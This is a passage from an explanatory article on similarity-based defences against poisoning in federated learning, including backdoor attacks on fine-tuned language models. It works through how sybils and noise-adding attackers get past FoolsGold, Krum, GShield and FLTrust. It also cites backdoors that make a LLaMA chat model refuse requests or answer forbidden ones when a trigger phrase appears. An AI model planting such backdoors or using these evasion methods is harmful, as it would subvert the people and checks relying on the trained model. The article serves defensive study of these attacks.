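# Do similarity-based poisoning defences in federated learning work across tasks?

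## Federated learning, poisoned updates and what counts as a task

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the model's weights to a central server, which combines the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had in mind data such as the text people type on their phones, which is useful for training but often too private to collect.

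The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check whether an update came from honest training, and a malicious client can send any update. Similarity-based defences compare the updates with one another, or with a reference that the server trusts, and remove or discount those that look suspiciously similar or different. Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026) report in *Federated Dataset Simulation* that the vast majority of empirical studies of federated learning use image classification at about the scale of CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. A hospital or a company fine-tuning a language model needs to know whether a defence that works on such images will also work on its own task.

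### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round *t* the server holds a model with weights *w*ₜ, which is just a long list of numbers. It picks some of the clients, usually at random, and sends them *w*ₜ. Client *k* then runs ordinary gradient descent on its own *n*ₖ examples, perhaps passing over them several times, and ends up with slightly different weights. The difference between its new weights and *w*ₜ is its update, Δₖ. The server collects the updates and adds their weighted average to the old model:

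$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k$$

If one client has 300 examples and another has 100, their updates count for three quarters and one quarter. The server then sends the new model to a fresh selection of clients, and the process repeats. McMahan and colleagues call this federated averaging, or FedAvg, and in most of their experiments a tenth of the clients took part in each round. The formula does not account for whether a client can be trusted. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) points out that an attacker can even inflate its example count, *n*ₖ, by copying its own data.

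Honest clients do not send identical updates either. If one phone's owner writes about football and another's writes about knitting, their phones' updates will change the model in different ways. Researchers call such data non-IID, meaning not "independent and identically distributed". McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case from MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They sorted the training images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so most clients had examples of only two digits.

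Later studies mostly draw the shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of proportions that add up to one. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five clients, in which the draw for one class might send them 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3% of the images. The procedure repeats for every class. A parameter α controls how uneven the draws are. Clients differ sharply when α is 0.1 and are nearly alike when it is 100.

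### How clients poison a model

In a label-flipping attack, the malicious client changes the labels on its training examples and then trains as instructed. It may relabel a single class or all of them. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) uses a version with *C* classes in which label *c* becomes *C* − *c* − 1, so with ten digits every 0 becomes a 9 and every 1 becomes an 8.

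A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In the notation of *GShield* (2025), slightly adapted, the attacker wants *F*(*x* + τ) = *y*\*, where *F* is the model, *x* an ordinary input, τ the trigger and *y*\* the attacker's preferred output. For an image classifier, τ might be a small pattern in one corner of the image. For a language model, it can be a phrase. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives "Discussing OpenAI" as an example, and the attacks it studies include making the model refuse a request or answer with negative sentiment.

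Other attackers only want to make the model worse. Their untargeted attacks include reversing the sign of an update or adding random noise to it before sending it. These are examples of model poisoning, in which the client changes the update directly. Label flipping is data poisoning because it changes the training data instead. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) treats both kinds of poisoning as untargeted and lists backdoors separately, while *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recognises targeted and untargeted forms of each. The second, wider usage is more useful here.

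An attacker can also multiply its influence by joining under several identities, known as sybils. Fung and colleagues show in a small experiment that only a few are needed. Ten honest clients each held the images of one MNIST digit. They trained a single-layer classifier with 7,840 weights for 3,000 rounds, and each client used 50 random examples per round. The researchers then added one or two malicious clients, whose data consisted of 1s labelled as 7s.

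| | No attack | One malicious client | Two malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s classified as 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy on 1s | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on the other digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Only one of the ten honest clients had any 1s, so two sybils had twice its influence on that digit. Accuracy on the other nine clients' digits fell by 1.4 percentage points, which an operator could easily attribute to chance.

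The way the researchers divided the data affects detection more than it affects the attack. If each honest client had held a tenth of the 1s, their combined influence on that digit would still have been about one client's worth, but their updates would have looked much more alike. With one digit per client, honest updates point in very different directions, while the sybils' updates point the same way because they all train on the same mislabelled 1s. FoolsGold, the defence the paper proposes, relies on this contrast when it reduces the weight of clients whose updates resemble each other.

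### Measuring resemblance and detection

To say that two updates resemble each other, one needs a measure, and the two common ones can disagree. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two updates *u* and *v*, treated as points. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, treated as arrows:

$$d(u,v) = \lVert u - v \rVert, \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

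Suppose a model has only two weights and one client sends the update (3, 4). A second client sends (6, 8), which is the same change at double the size. The cosine similarity between the two updates is 1, the highest possible value, and the distance between them is 5. A third client sends (4, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the first update and is about 1.4 away from it. The closest match to (3, 4) is therefore (6, 8) by cosine similarity and (4, 3) by distance. An update of (−3, −4), in exactly the opposite direction, would have a cosine similarity of −1 to the first.

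Fung and colleagues, who designed FoolsGold, prefer cosine similarity because an attacker can rescale its updates to make them look different, whereas changing their direction away from the malicious goal weakens the attack. An update's size is also a poor indicator of whether a client is honest, since it depends on things like the client's learning rate. Chen and colleagues make the same point about language models. However, cosine similarity can't detect a very large update that points in an ordinary direction. FoolsGold leaves such attacks to other defences that check magnitude. Krum, an older rule that Wang and colleagues describe, uses Euclidean distance instead.

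Whatever measure it uses, a defence can miss malicious updates or flag honest ones. Its true positive rate is the share of malicious updates it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest ones it flags. Suppose four of ten clients send malicious updates, and a defence flags three of those updates and one of the six honest ones. Its true positive rate is 75% and its false positive rate is about 17%. Neither rate means much alone, since a defence that flagged every update would have a rate of 100% on both.

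Attack success rate instead describes the trained model. It is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, which in the MNIST experiment is the share of 1s classified as 7s. Users ultimately care about this rate, but it is an unreliable guide to detection. It can be low because the attack was weak. Chen and colleagues report success rates from 10% to 80% in their experiments, partly, they suggest, because the model learns the malicious pattern more slowly when training is limited. The rate can also be high for reasons unrelated to the trigger. In one of their tests, the attacker wanted a LLaMA chat model to answer requests that it should refuse. Under plain averaging, the success rate was 48% with the trigger and 44% without it.

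This makes papers hard to compare. FoolsGold adjusts clients' weights on a continuous scale instead of flagging clients, and its evaluation measures attack success and model accuracy. Even excellent results on these measures don't show how well a defence distinguished malicious clients from honest ones.

### Five things that "task" can mean

Moving from an MNIST classifier to a chat model changes at least five things, each of which can also change without the others: the type of data, the model's output, its architecture, the weights that the clients train, and how the data is divided among the clients.

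The type of data a model takes in does not determine the type of output it produces. Sherpa.ai (2026), in *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*, fine-tuned language models on medical exam questions and on the sentiment of financial texts. Every valid answer in these tasks comes from a short fixed list, so the models in effect choose a class. Image segmentation, by contrast, labels the regions within a picture and gives the picture as a whole no single class. The type of output also affects how an attacker can poison a model. Label flipping only works where there are labels to flip, so an attacker who poisons a text generator has to supply whole responses for it to imitate.

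Architecture can vary while the data and output stay the same. For face recognition, Fung and colleagues used two networks, one with 727,000 weights and one with 128 million.

Clients can also differ in which weights they train. Retraining a large language model in full takes a lot of computation, so clients often use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The LLaMA model in Chen and colleagues' experiments has more than 6.7 billion weights, but a client using LoRA leaves those unchanged and sends updates only for 16,777,216 added weights. The underlying architecture is the same, but the vector that the server can compare is about 400 times shorter than it would be with full retraining. Sometimes the defence compares only part of what it receives. For the two face-recognition networks, FoolsGold used only the final layer.

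The fifth component, the division of data, is the one most often mistaken for a difference in data type. The two have varied together since the founding paper, in which McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, divided Shakespeare's plays by speaking role, with 1,146 roles as clients, and shuffled CIFAR-10 evenly because it has no natural users. With the same training settings, the model for MNIST took 229 rounds to reach its target accuracy with the non-IID division, against 20 with shuffled data. On Shakespeare, the non-IID division took 41 rounds, against 192 with shuffled data. It would be a mistake, or at least premature, to conclude that text copes better with non-IID clients than images do, because the digit split deprives most clients of eight classes out of ten, while a Shakespearean role with a decent number of lines contains most of the alphabet. The researchers guess that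 local training was more valuable on Shakespeare because some roles had a lot of data.

In common benchmarks, the type of data is tied to how it is split between clients. According to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, standard image sets such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet have no built-in differences between clients, so researchers have to create them. The text sets Shakespeare and Sentiment140 already come divided by role or by user. A study that adds a text set to its image experiments therefore tends to change the split as well, and may attribute an effect of the split to the data type. FEMNIST is a useful exception because its images of handwritten characters are already grouped by writer.

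Applying a Dirichlet split to text does not solve the problem either. The split needs one class label per example. When Sherpa.ai applied it to multiple-choice questions, the label was the letter of the correct answer, so clients received different proportions of questions answered A, B, C or D. A client with a disproportionate number of C answers may still have the same subjects and vocabulary as the others, which is a much milder difference than having only images of the digit 3. *MoE Router-Guided Clustering for Heterogeneous Federated Instruction Tuning* (2026) instead gives each client a single category of instruction, such as question answering. *Adaptive Federated Distillation for Multi-Domain Non-IID Textual Data* (2025) varies the mix of labels and the domain of the language separately. These setups are all "non-IID text", but there is no reason to expect them to produce the same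 updates.

Siomos and colleagues measured how the split alone affects the differences between clients' images. They divided one image set, Tiny-ImageNet, among ten clients in several ways and calculated a standard distance between the clients' sets of image features. The distance was 6.6 for a random split, 39 for a Dirichlet split with α at 0.1 (which most researchers would call severe), and 146 for a split that grouped images by visual content. Larger distances need not produce equally large differences between updates, since a model can learn to ignore some kinds of variation. Still, Nguyen and colleagues hold that the choice of split directly determines how similar client updates are, and these defences measure that similarity.

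### The question in testable form

Similarity-based defences therefore depend on a gap between honest and malicious updates. For defences that compare clients with each other, one can define the gap as the average cosine similarity among malicious clients minus the average among honest ones. For defences with a trusted reference, it is the difference between how closely honest and malicious updates match that reference. Fung and colleagues found that malicious updates were more similar to each other than honest ones were in small classifiers, and Chen and colleagues later found the same pattern in language models.

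Honest clients' updates can resemble each other more than sybils' updates do. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), the honest clients were hospitals, whose updates were similar because they reflected the same clinical signal. FoolsGold still worked against identical sybils. But when each sybil added enough random noise of its own, the sybils' updates became less alike than the hospitals', and FoolsGold reduced the hospitals' weight instead.

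A defence has task generality if it keeps its true and false positive rates, without retuning, when the task changes. Testing for that means changing one of the task's five components (data type, output, architecture, trained weights or the division of data among clients) while keeping the other four, the attack and the defence's thresholds fixed. These tests show whether the gap between honest and malicious updates survives each change, including when the same data is only divided differently among clients.

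## How the defences turn similarity into a decision

Once the server has compared the updates, it needs a rule for acting on the results. FoolsGold lowers the weight of clients whose updates are very similar, on the theory that they are one attacker's sybils. Krum treats outliers as malicious, so it picks the update with the closest neighbours and discards the rest. FLTrust compares each client's update with one the server computes from its own data. The same update can get full weight from FoolsGold and none from Krum, and which is right depends on how much the honest clients vary.

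*FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026) calls only FoolsGold and related defences "similarity-based", and classes Krum as robust statistics and FLTrust as validation. But all three defences turn a cosine or a distance between updates into a weight, so a new task can disrupt any of them by changing those values.

### FoolsGold and CONTRA

FoolsGold begins by adding up everything that each client *i* has sent so far:

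$$H_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{i,t}$$

Fung and colleagues compare these sums because updates from a single round are noisy. Each client trains on a small random sample of its data, so two sybils with the same goal can send updates that point in different directions. Suppose one sybil sends (1, 2) and then (1, −2), while the other sends (1, −2) and then (1, 1.5). Their cosine similarity is −0.6 in the first round and about −0.5 in the second. The sums are (2, 0) and (2, −0.5), which have a cosine similarity of 0.97.

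The server then computes the cosine similarity *c*ᵢⱼ between every pair of sums. It can give more importance to the weights that most affect the model's output, because otherwise sybils could look different by adding arbitrary values to weights that don't matter. Fung and colleagues judge importance by the size of the weights in the model's final layer, which act directly on the class probabilities. They leave the deeper layers of neural networks out of this calculation because the influence of those weights is harder to work out. Most of the paper's experiments used neither the history nor the importance weighting, so their results come from a simpler rule than the full algorithm.

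For each client, FoolsGold finds the highest similarity to any other client:

$$v_i = \max_{j \neq i} c_{ij}$$

It uses the maximum similarity because one closely matching client is enough to raise suspicion. An average could make a sybil look less suspicious, because it would include the sybil's low similarity to many honest clients.

An honest client may resemble a sybil by accident, so the next step, called pardoning, reduces some of the similarities. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023) give the rule in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*. If *v*ᵢ is smaller than *v*ⱼ, the server multiplies *c*ᵢⱼ by *v*ᵢ/*v*ⱼ, where *c*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between clients *i* and *j*, and *v*ᵢ is client *i*'s highest similarity to any other client. Suppose an honest client's closest match is a sybil, with a similarity of 0.6, and that sybil has a similarity of 0.99 to an accomplice. The honest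 client's similarity to the sybil falls to 0.6 × 0.6/0.99, or about 0.36, while the sybil's similarity to its accomplice stays at 0.99.

FoolsGold now gives each client a provisional weight, αᵢ, equal to one minus its highest remaining similarity. It divides all these weights by the largest of them, so that at least one client keeps full influence. Fung and colleagues justify this by assuming that at least one client is honest. The last step pushes the weights towards the extremes:

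$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

Results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. The server multiplies each client's current update by its α and adds the products to the model.

The formula has two cut-offs. When κ is 1, as in the paper's main tests, a client whose weight before this step is below about 0.38 gets zero weight, and one above about 0.62 gets full weight. A larger κ lowers only the upper cut-off. Because the division comes first, both cut-offs are relative to the most distinctive client in the round. FoolsGold doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers, which is an advantage over Krum, but it does depend on no honest client being far less distinctive than the most distinctive one.

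*CONTRA* (Awan, Luo and Li, 2021) keeps most of this procedure but changes two parts. It measures a client's suspiciousness, τ, by averaging the client's *k* highest similarities instead of taking only the highest. The operator chooses *k* from an estimate of the number of attackers. If a sybil has fewer than *k* accomplices, the average includes similarities to honest clients, which usually lowers the sybil's τ.

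CONTRA also gives every client a reputation, *r*, which starts at 1. If τ is above a preset threshold *t*, the client's reputation falls by a small amount Δ (here a single number, not an update). Otherwise it rises by the same amount. The reputation affects whether the client takes part in later rounds:

$$p_i = C + \lambda r_i, \qquad \lambda = C(1-C)$$

*C* is the fraction of clients that the server uses in each round. When *C* is 0.1, a client with a reputation of 1 has a *p* of 0.19, and a client with a reputation of 0.9 has a *p* of 0.181. The server ranks the clients by *p* and takes those at the top, so even this small drop can exclude a client. An honest client that resembles its peers may therefore lose its place in later rounds as well as its weight in the current one. Awan and colleagues retuned their defence when the task changed, setting Δ to 0.1 for image classification and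 0.05 for a set of loan records.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum is older than FoolsGold and starts from the opposite assumption. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) wanted a rule that could tolerate "Byzantine" machines, a distributed computing term for machines that may behave in any way. They first prove that averaging can't tolerate even one. If *n* clients have equal weight and an attacker wants their average to be *U*, it sends *nU* minus the sum of everyone else's updates. This assumes that the attacker can see those updates, which is pessimistic but sensible for a security proof.

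If the server instead chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, two attackers can work together to make it choose a malicious one. For example, in a model with a single weight, three honest clients might send 0.9, 1 and 1.1. One attacker sends 97 and the other sends 25, which is the average of all five values. The server chooses 25 because the average minimises the sum of squared distances.

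Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. The operator supplies *f*, the number of malicious clients to guard against, and the server scores each update by its distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours only:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

*N*(*i*) is that set of neighbours. The server applies only the update with the lowest score. In the one-weight example with *f* = 2, each score uses one neighbour. The honest updates score 0.01, and the attacker's update of 25 scores about 571.

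Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's choice points, on average, in roughly the right direction under three conditions. There must be enough clients, with 2*f* + 2 < *n*. Honest updates must be independent draws from one distribution, whose average is the true gradient *g* (the direction in which the error changes fastest). And they must not scatter too widely around it:

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

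$$\eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

Here √*d* σ is the typical distance between an honest update and *g*, and *d* is the number of weights. With five clients and *f* = 1, η is about 4.2, so the typical distance has to be less than 24% of the length of *g*. With 100 clients and *f* = 10, it has to be less than 5%. Krum may well work outside these limits, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the proof doesn't cover those cases.

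Honest machines can reduce σ by using larger batches of examples, which reduces the noise from random sampling. Larger batches don't help with non-IID data, because a client that has only images of the digit 3 will not become more like a client with only 7s by using more of its 3s at once. The proof assumes that every honest machine samples from the same data, which is a natural assumption in a data centre but much less so across phones or hospitals.

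Discarding all but one update also wastes most of the honest clients' work. Multi-Krum computes the same scores but averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*, part of the open-source federated learning framework Flower, has settings for the number of malicious clients and the number of updates to keep. Keeping one update gives ordinary Krum, and keeping all of them gives plain averaging. When Fung and colleagues compared Multi-Krum with FoolsGold, they removed the *f* highest-scoring updates and gave Multi-Krum the exact number of sybils, which they acknowledge a real operator wouldn't know.

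### FLAME and GShield

Clustering defences look for a dense group of clients and exclude those outside it. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) combines clustering with two other steps because backdoored models don't all look alike. One may point in an unusual direction, or point in an ordinary direction but be unusually large, and a careful attacker can keep both direction and size close to normal. FLAME uses clustering to exclude models with unusual directions, clips oversized models to limit their influence, and then adds random noise to the combined model to erase any remaining backdoor. Noise also harms ordinary accuracy, so FLAME filters and clips first to reduce the amount needed.

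The clustering step uses cosine distance, which is one minus cosine similarity. FLAME measures it between the clients' whole local models rather than their updates. The two measurements can differ so much that a threshold chosen for updates would be useless for whole models. For example, suppose the current global model is (10, 10, 10), an honest client sends the update (1, 0, 0), and a malicious client sends (−1, 0.5, 0). The updates have a cosine similarity of −0.89. The resulting models, (11, 10, 10) and (9, 10.5, 10), have a cosine similarity of 0.994, because most of each vector is the global model that both clients started from.

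FLAME avoids fixed distance thresholds by using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, determines the number of groups and marks the remaining points as outliers. Nguyen and colleagues rejected clustering methods with a preset number of groups because, if the server always makes two groups, an attacker can insert two different backdoors, and at least one of them may be grouped with honest clients.

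The server still has to decide how large an acceptable group must be. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) follows FLAME's settings and requires a group to contain at least half of the clients. The paper argues that such a group will be mostly honest because attackers are in the minority. Group size alone doesn't guarantee this, since if 40 of 100 clients are malicious, a group of 51 could contain all 40 and only 11 honest clients. The defence keeps attackers out because honest clients' models are close to each other, which depends on the clients' data. The paper also projects the models into fewer dimensions before clustering them, arguing that cosine similarity becomes less reliable when there are very many weights.

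*GShield* tries to learn how similar honest clients normally are. During an initial set of "safe rounds", the server takes each client's last-layer gradient, computes the cosine similarities and splits the clients into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. It treats the larger, denser group as honest and records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities within it. At the end of the safe rounds it averages these figures to get μ and σ, and from then on it accepts a client only if

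$$\frac{|\text{sim}_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \leq z_\alpha$$

where simᵢ is the client's similarity score and *z*_α is a cut-off chosen by the operator. If μ is 0.6, σ is 0.1 and the cut-off is 2, the server accepts scores from 0.4 to 0.8. It rejects a client at 0.3 for being too different and a client at 0.9 for being too similar. GShield therefore starts out like FLAME, with distance as the warning sign, and ends up penalising unusual closeness too.

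The paper presents GShield as needing no prior knowledge of the attackers and no assumption about how the data is divided. This is hard to reconcile with the safe rounds, in which the server assumes there are no attackers. The experiments met that assumption because malicious clients joined only after 5, 10 or 15 rounds, but an operator who opens training to the public from the first day can't guarantee it. The learned range also stays fixed after the safe rounds, so if honest clients become more or less alike as the model improves, GShield will start to reject them.

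### FLTrust

FLTrust takes its standard of honest behaviour from the server. The server holds a small clean dataset, known as the root dataset, and in each round it trains the current model on this data just as a client would. The result is a trusted update, Δ₀. Each client gets a trust score according to how closely its update points in the same direction:

$$s_i = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\bigr)$$

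The server rescales every client's update to the length of Δ₀, so that an attacker gains nothing by sending a huge one, and takes an average weighted by trust:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\,\Delta_i$$

The server gives zero weight to an update at more than a right angle to Δ₀. A client's trust score doesn't depend on the other clients, so honest clients needn't be in the majority or resemble one another. The server also makes only one comparison per client. Comparing every pair among 100 clients takes 4,950 comparisons, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse point out that this number grows quadratically, which limits how far FoolsGold can scale.

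FLTrust needs someone to supply a root dataset that is free of poison and suits the task the clients are learning. A server with photographs of animals can't produce a useful reference for a model that classifies X-rays. Collecting suitable data may defeat part of the purpose of federated learning. Awan and colleagues add that FLTrust may penalise honest clients whose data differs from the root dataset. Even data for the right task can be a poor reference if it covers only part of the clients' data.

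### Two rounds worked by hand

Two small examples show how differently the rules behave. Both use a model with three weights, five clients and a single round, so FoolsGold has no earlier updates to add up. FoolsGold uses κ = 1 and Krum uses *f* = 1, so Krum scores each update by its distance to its two nearest neighbours.

In Case A, each of the three honest clients changes a different weight, as might happen if each had images of a different digit. Two sybils try to push the first weight down.

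| Case A | Update | Highest cosine | FoolsGold weight | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Honest 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.55 | 1 | 2.22 |
| Honest 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Malicious 1 | (−1, 0.5, 0) | 0.99 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Malicious 2 | (−0.9, 0.6, 0) | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

FoolsGold weights every client correctly here. The sybils' updates have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so their provisional weights are below 0.01 and the final step reduces them to 0. Honest client 2 partly resembles the sybils because it also increases the model's second weight. Pardoning lowers its highest similarity from 0.55 to 0.31, so it keeps full weight. Without pardoning, its weight would have been only 0.28.

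Krum selects the second malicious update. The squared distance between the sybils is only 0.02, compared with 2 between any two honest updates. Client 2 has the lowest score of the honest clients, 2.22, but only because its two nearest neighbours are the sybils. If Multi-Krum removes the one update with the highest score, it removes honest client 1 or 3, which are tied, and averages both malicious updates with the remaining honest ones.

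In the example above, Krum was set to guard against one attacker but faced two, and its proof requires at least seven clients for two attackers. Adding two honest clients with directions of their own, which takes two more weights, and setting *f* to 2 meets that requirement. Krum then considers three neighbours for each update and still selects the second malicious one, with a score of 3.16 against 4.22 for the best honest client. The proof doesn't cover this case because the honest updates vary too much. If the five honest updates represent the distribution of honest updates, their typical distance from the average is twice the average's length, and the proof allows about 14% of that length.

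In Case B the honest clients nearly agree, as they might if each had a random sample of the same data. There is only one attacker.

| Case B | Update | Highest cosine | FoolsGold weight | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | (1, 0.1, 0) | 0.995 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Honest 2 | (1, 0, 0.1) | 0.995 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Honest 3 | (1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.995 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Honest 4 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.995 | 0 | 0.02 |
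| Malicious | (−1, 1, 0) | −0.63 | 1 | 9.63 |

The four honest updates tie under Krum, so it selects the one from the lowest-numbered client. Multi-Krum removes the attacker's update and averages the rest. The proof covers this case comfortably, because the honest updates are typically 0.07 away from their average, which has a length of about 1.

FoolsGold keeps only the malicious update. If giving an update a weight of 0 counts as flagging it, the true positive rate is 0% and the false positive rate is 100%, compared with 100% and 0% in Case A. The server would have done better with no defence, because a plain average of the five updates, (0.6, 0.24, 0.04), at least moves the model's first parameter in the same direction as the honest updates. FoolsGold moves the model by (−1, 1, 0).

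The step responsible is the division by the largest weight. If the attacker leaves, the honest clients' provisional weights are all about 0.005, the division raises them to nearly 1, and every client keeps full influence. When the attacker joins, its provisional weight is far larger than theirs. Dividing by that number leaves the honest clients at about 0.01, well below the cut-off of 0.38. (Taken literally, the pardoning rule multiplies two negative numbers here and gives the attacker a similarity of 0.45, but its weight still ends up at 1.)

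Fung and colleagues say that FoolsGold can't recognise a lone attacker and recommend pairing it with a method that detects a limited number of attackers, such as Multi-Krum. The pairing works on both examples if Multi-Krum runs first and removes one update. Multi-Krum removes the attacker in Case B. In Case A it removes an honest client and FoolsGold then eliminates the sybils, so the model avoids the attack but loses that client's contribution. However, the pairing also requires a value for *f*. If Case B had a second attacker who sent (−1, −1, 0) and *f* stayed at 1, Multi-Krum would remove one attacker and FoolsGold would give all the weight to the other.

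Sybils can also exploit Case B, as long as they don't copy each other too closely. Two sybils could take the lone attacker's place and send updates that point away from the honest clients' updates. If the sybils' updates are identical, FoolsGold gives them a weight of 0 and the honest clients keep their weights. If the sybils' updates have a cosine similarity of 0.98, they are less alike than the honest clients' updates, so FoolsGold keeps the sybils and drops everyone else. The hospitals in the health-records study had the same problem once the sybils added their own noise.

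The other defences can fail for different reasons. CONTRA with *k* = 1 scores the sybils in Case A at 0.99, as FoolsGold does. With *k* = 2 it scores them at 0.72 and 0.77, because each has only one accomplice, and a threshold of 0.8 would miss both. Clustering runs into the problem with majorities, because the three updates closest to each other in Case A come from the two sybils and honest client 2. If the attack began during GShield's safe rounds, the best two-way split of the similarities would group those three together, and GShield would learn what honest clients look like from a group that was two-thirds malicious.

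FLTrust can handle both cases with a suitable root dataset. In Case A, data covering all three honest clients' classes might give a trusted update of (1, 1, 1). Each honest client then has a trust score of 0.58, and both sybils have 0. In Case B, a trusted update of (1, 0, 0) gives the honest clients scores of about 0.99 or more and the attacker 0. However, FLTrust can fail if the root dataset is too narrow, even if nobody has poisoned it. If the server's data in Case A contains only honest client 2's class, so that the trusted update is (0, 1, 0), honest clients 1 and 3 score 0, while the sybils score 0.45 and 0.55 and hold half of the total trust. The first weight then moves by −0.43, compared with −0.18 under plain averaging.

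### What each rule assumes

These rules all assume something about how similar honest clients are to each other or to the server's data. FoolsGold and CONTRA assume that honest clients are more varied than the attackers. Krum, Multi-Krum and FLAME assume that honest clients are close together, and GShield assumes that they stay about as varied as they were at the start. FLTrust assumes nothing about how honest clients compare with each other, but it does assume that they all resemble the server's data.

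| Defence | What must hold | What the operator must set |
|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | Malicious clients are more alike than honest ones; there are at least two of them; every class has at least one honest client | κ; which weights to compare and how to rank their importance; whether to use history |
| CONTRA | As for FoolsGold; malicious clients make up less than half | Number of similarities to average, *k*; threshold *t*; reputation step Δ; λ |
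| Krum | Honest updates differ little relative to their average length; 2*f* + 2 < *n* | Number of malicious clients, *f* |
| Multi-Krum | As for Krum | *f*; number of updates to keep |
| FLAME | More than half the clients are honest, and their models point in similar directions | Minimum group size; FLAME estimates the noise level itself |
| GShield | No attackers during the safe rounds; honest similarities stay in the same range afterwards | Number of safe rounds; cut-off *z*_α |
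| FLTrust | The server has clean data that matches the clients' task and covers their variety | Contents and size of the root dataset; the server's own training settings |

Some of these settings concern the attacker. The right value of *f* is the same for an image classifier as for a chat model if the same number of clients are malicious. Others, such as CONTRA's threshold, GShield's range of accepted scores and the contents of FLTrust's root dataset, describe honest clients and may need to change even when the attacker doesn't. FoolsGold's cut-offs of 0.38 and 0.62 also describe honest clients, but they don't appear in the list of settings.

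## What theory predicts about changing the task

A new task can change how much honest updates vary, and so how well a defence works, even if the attacker behaves the same way. In *Dim-Krum*, Zhang, Su and Sun (2022) found that defences tested mainly on images did badly against backdoors in text classifiers. They traced the problem to a ratio they call relative backdoor strength, which depends on how much honest updates vary.

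### Relative backdoor strength

Take a single weight of the model. Honest clients' updates to that weight have an average of μ and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of σ. A backdoor shifts the malicious client's update by an extra amount *b*. The relative backdoor strength is

$$r = \frac{|b|}{\sigma}$$

A shift of 0.02 gives *r* = 4 if the honest spread is 0.005 and *r* = 0.1 if the spread is 0.2, so the same shift is easy to notice only in the first case.

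Zhang and colleagues then ask how often the backdoored update would look more normal than an honest one, meaning closer to μ. They assume that honest updates follow a bell curve, and that the malicious update is a random draw from the same curve plus the shift *b*. Measured in units of σ, the honest update is ε₁ away from μ and the malicious one is *r* + ε₂ away. The malicious update looks more normal when (*r* + ε₂)² is less than ε₁², which rearranges to

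$$(r+\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_1)(r+\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1) < 0$$

This happens when exactly one of the brackets is negative. The brackets are independent, and each is negative with probability Φ(−*r*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The probability of an error is therefore

$$P = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt 2}\right)\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

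| Relative backdoor strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the malicious update looks more normal | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Real defences compare many weights at once. For a set of weights *A*, Zhang and colleagues add up the squared distances from the honest averages and bound the chance that the malicious total is the smaller one:

$$P_A < \frac{4\sum_{j\in A}\sigma_j^2(\sigma_j^2+b_j^2)}{\left(\sum_{j\in A} b_j^2\right)^2}$$

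The numerator measures random variation and the denominator measures the backdoor's total effect. Adding a weight that the backdoor doesn't affect increases the numerator but not the denominator, which makes detection harder.

Suppose a model has a million weights with equal spread, and the backdoor shifts a thousand of them by one standard deviation. The bound over all million weights is about 4, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Over only the thousand shifted weights, the bound is 0.008. But a bound of 4 doesn't prove that the defence fails. If the weights vary independently, a sum over so many of them nearly follows a bell curve, so one can estimate the actual error.

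| Weights compared | Backdoored weights among them | Bound | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 31% |
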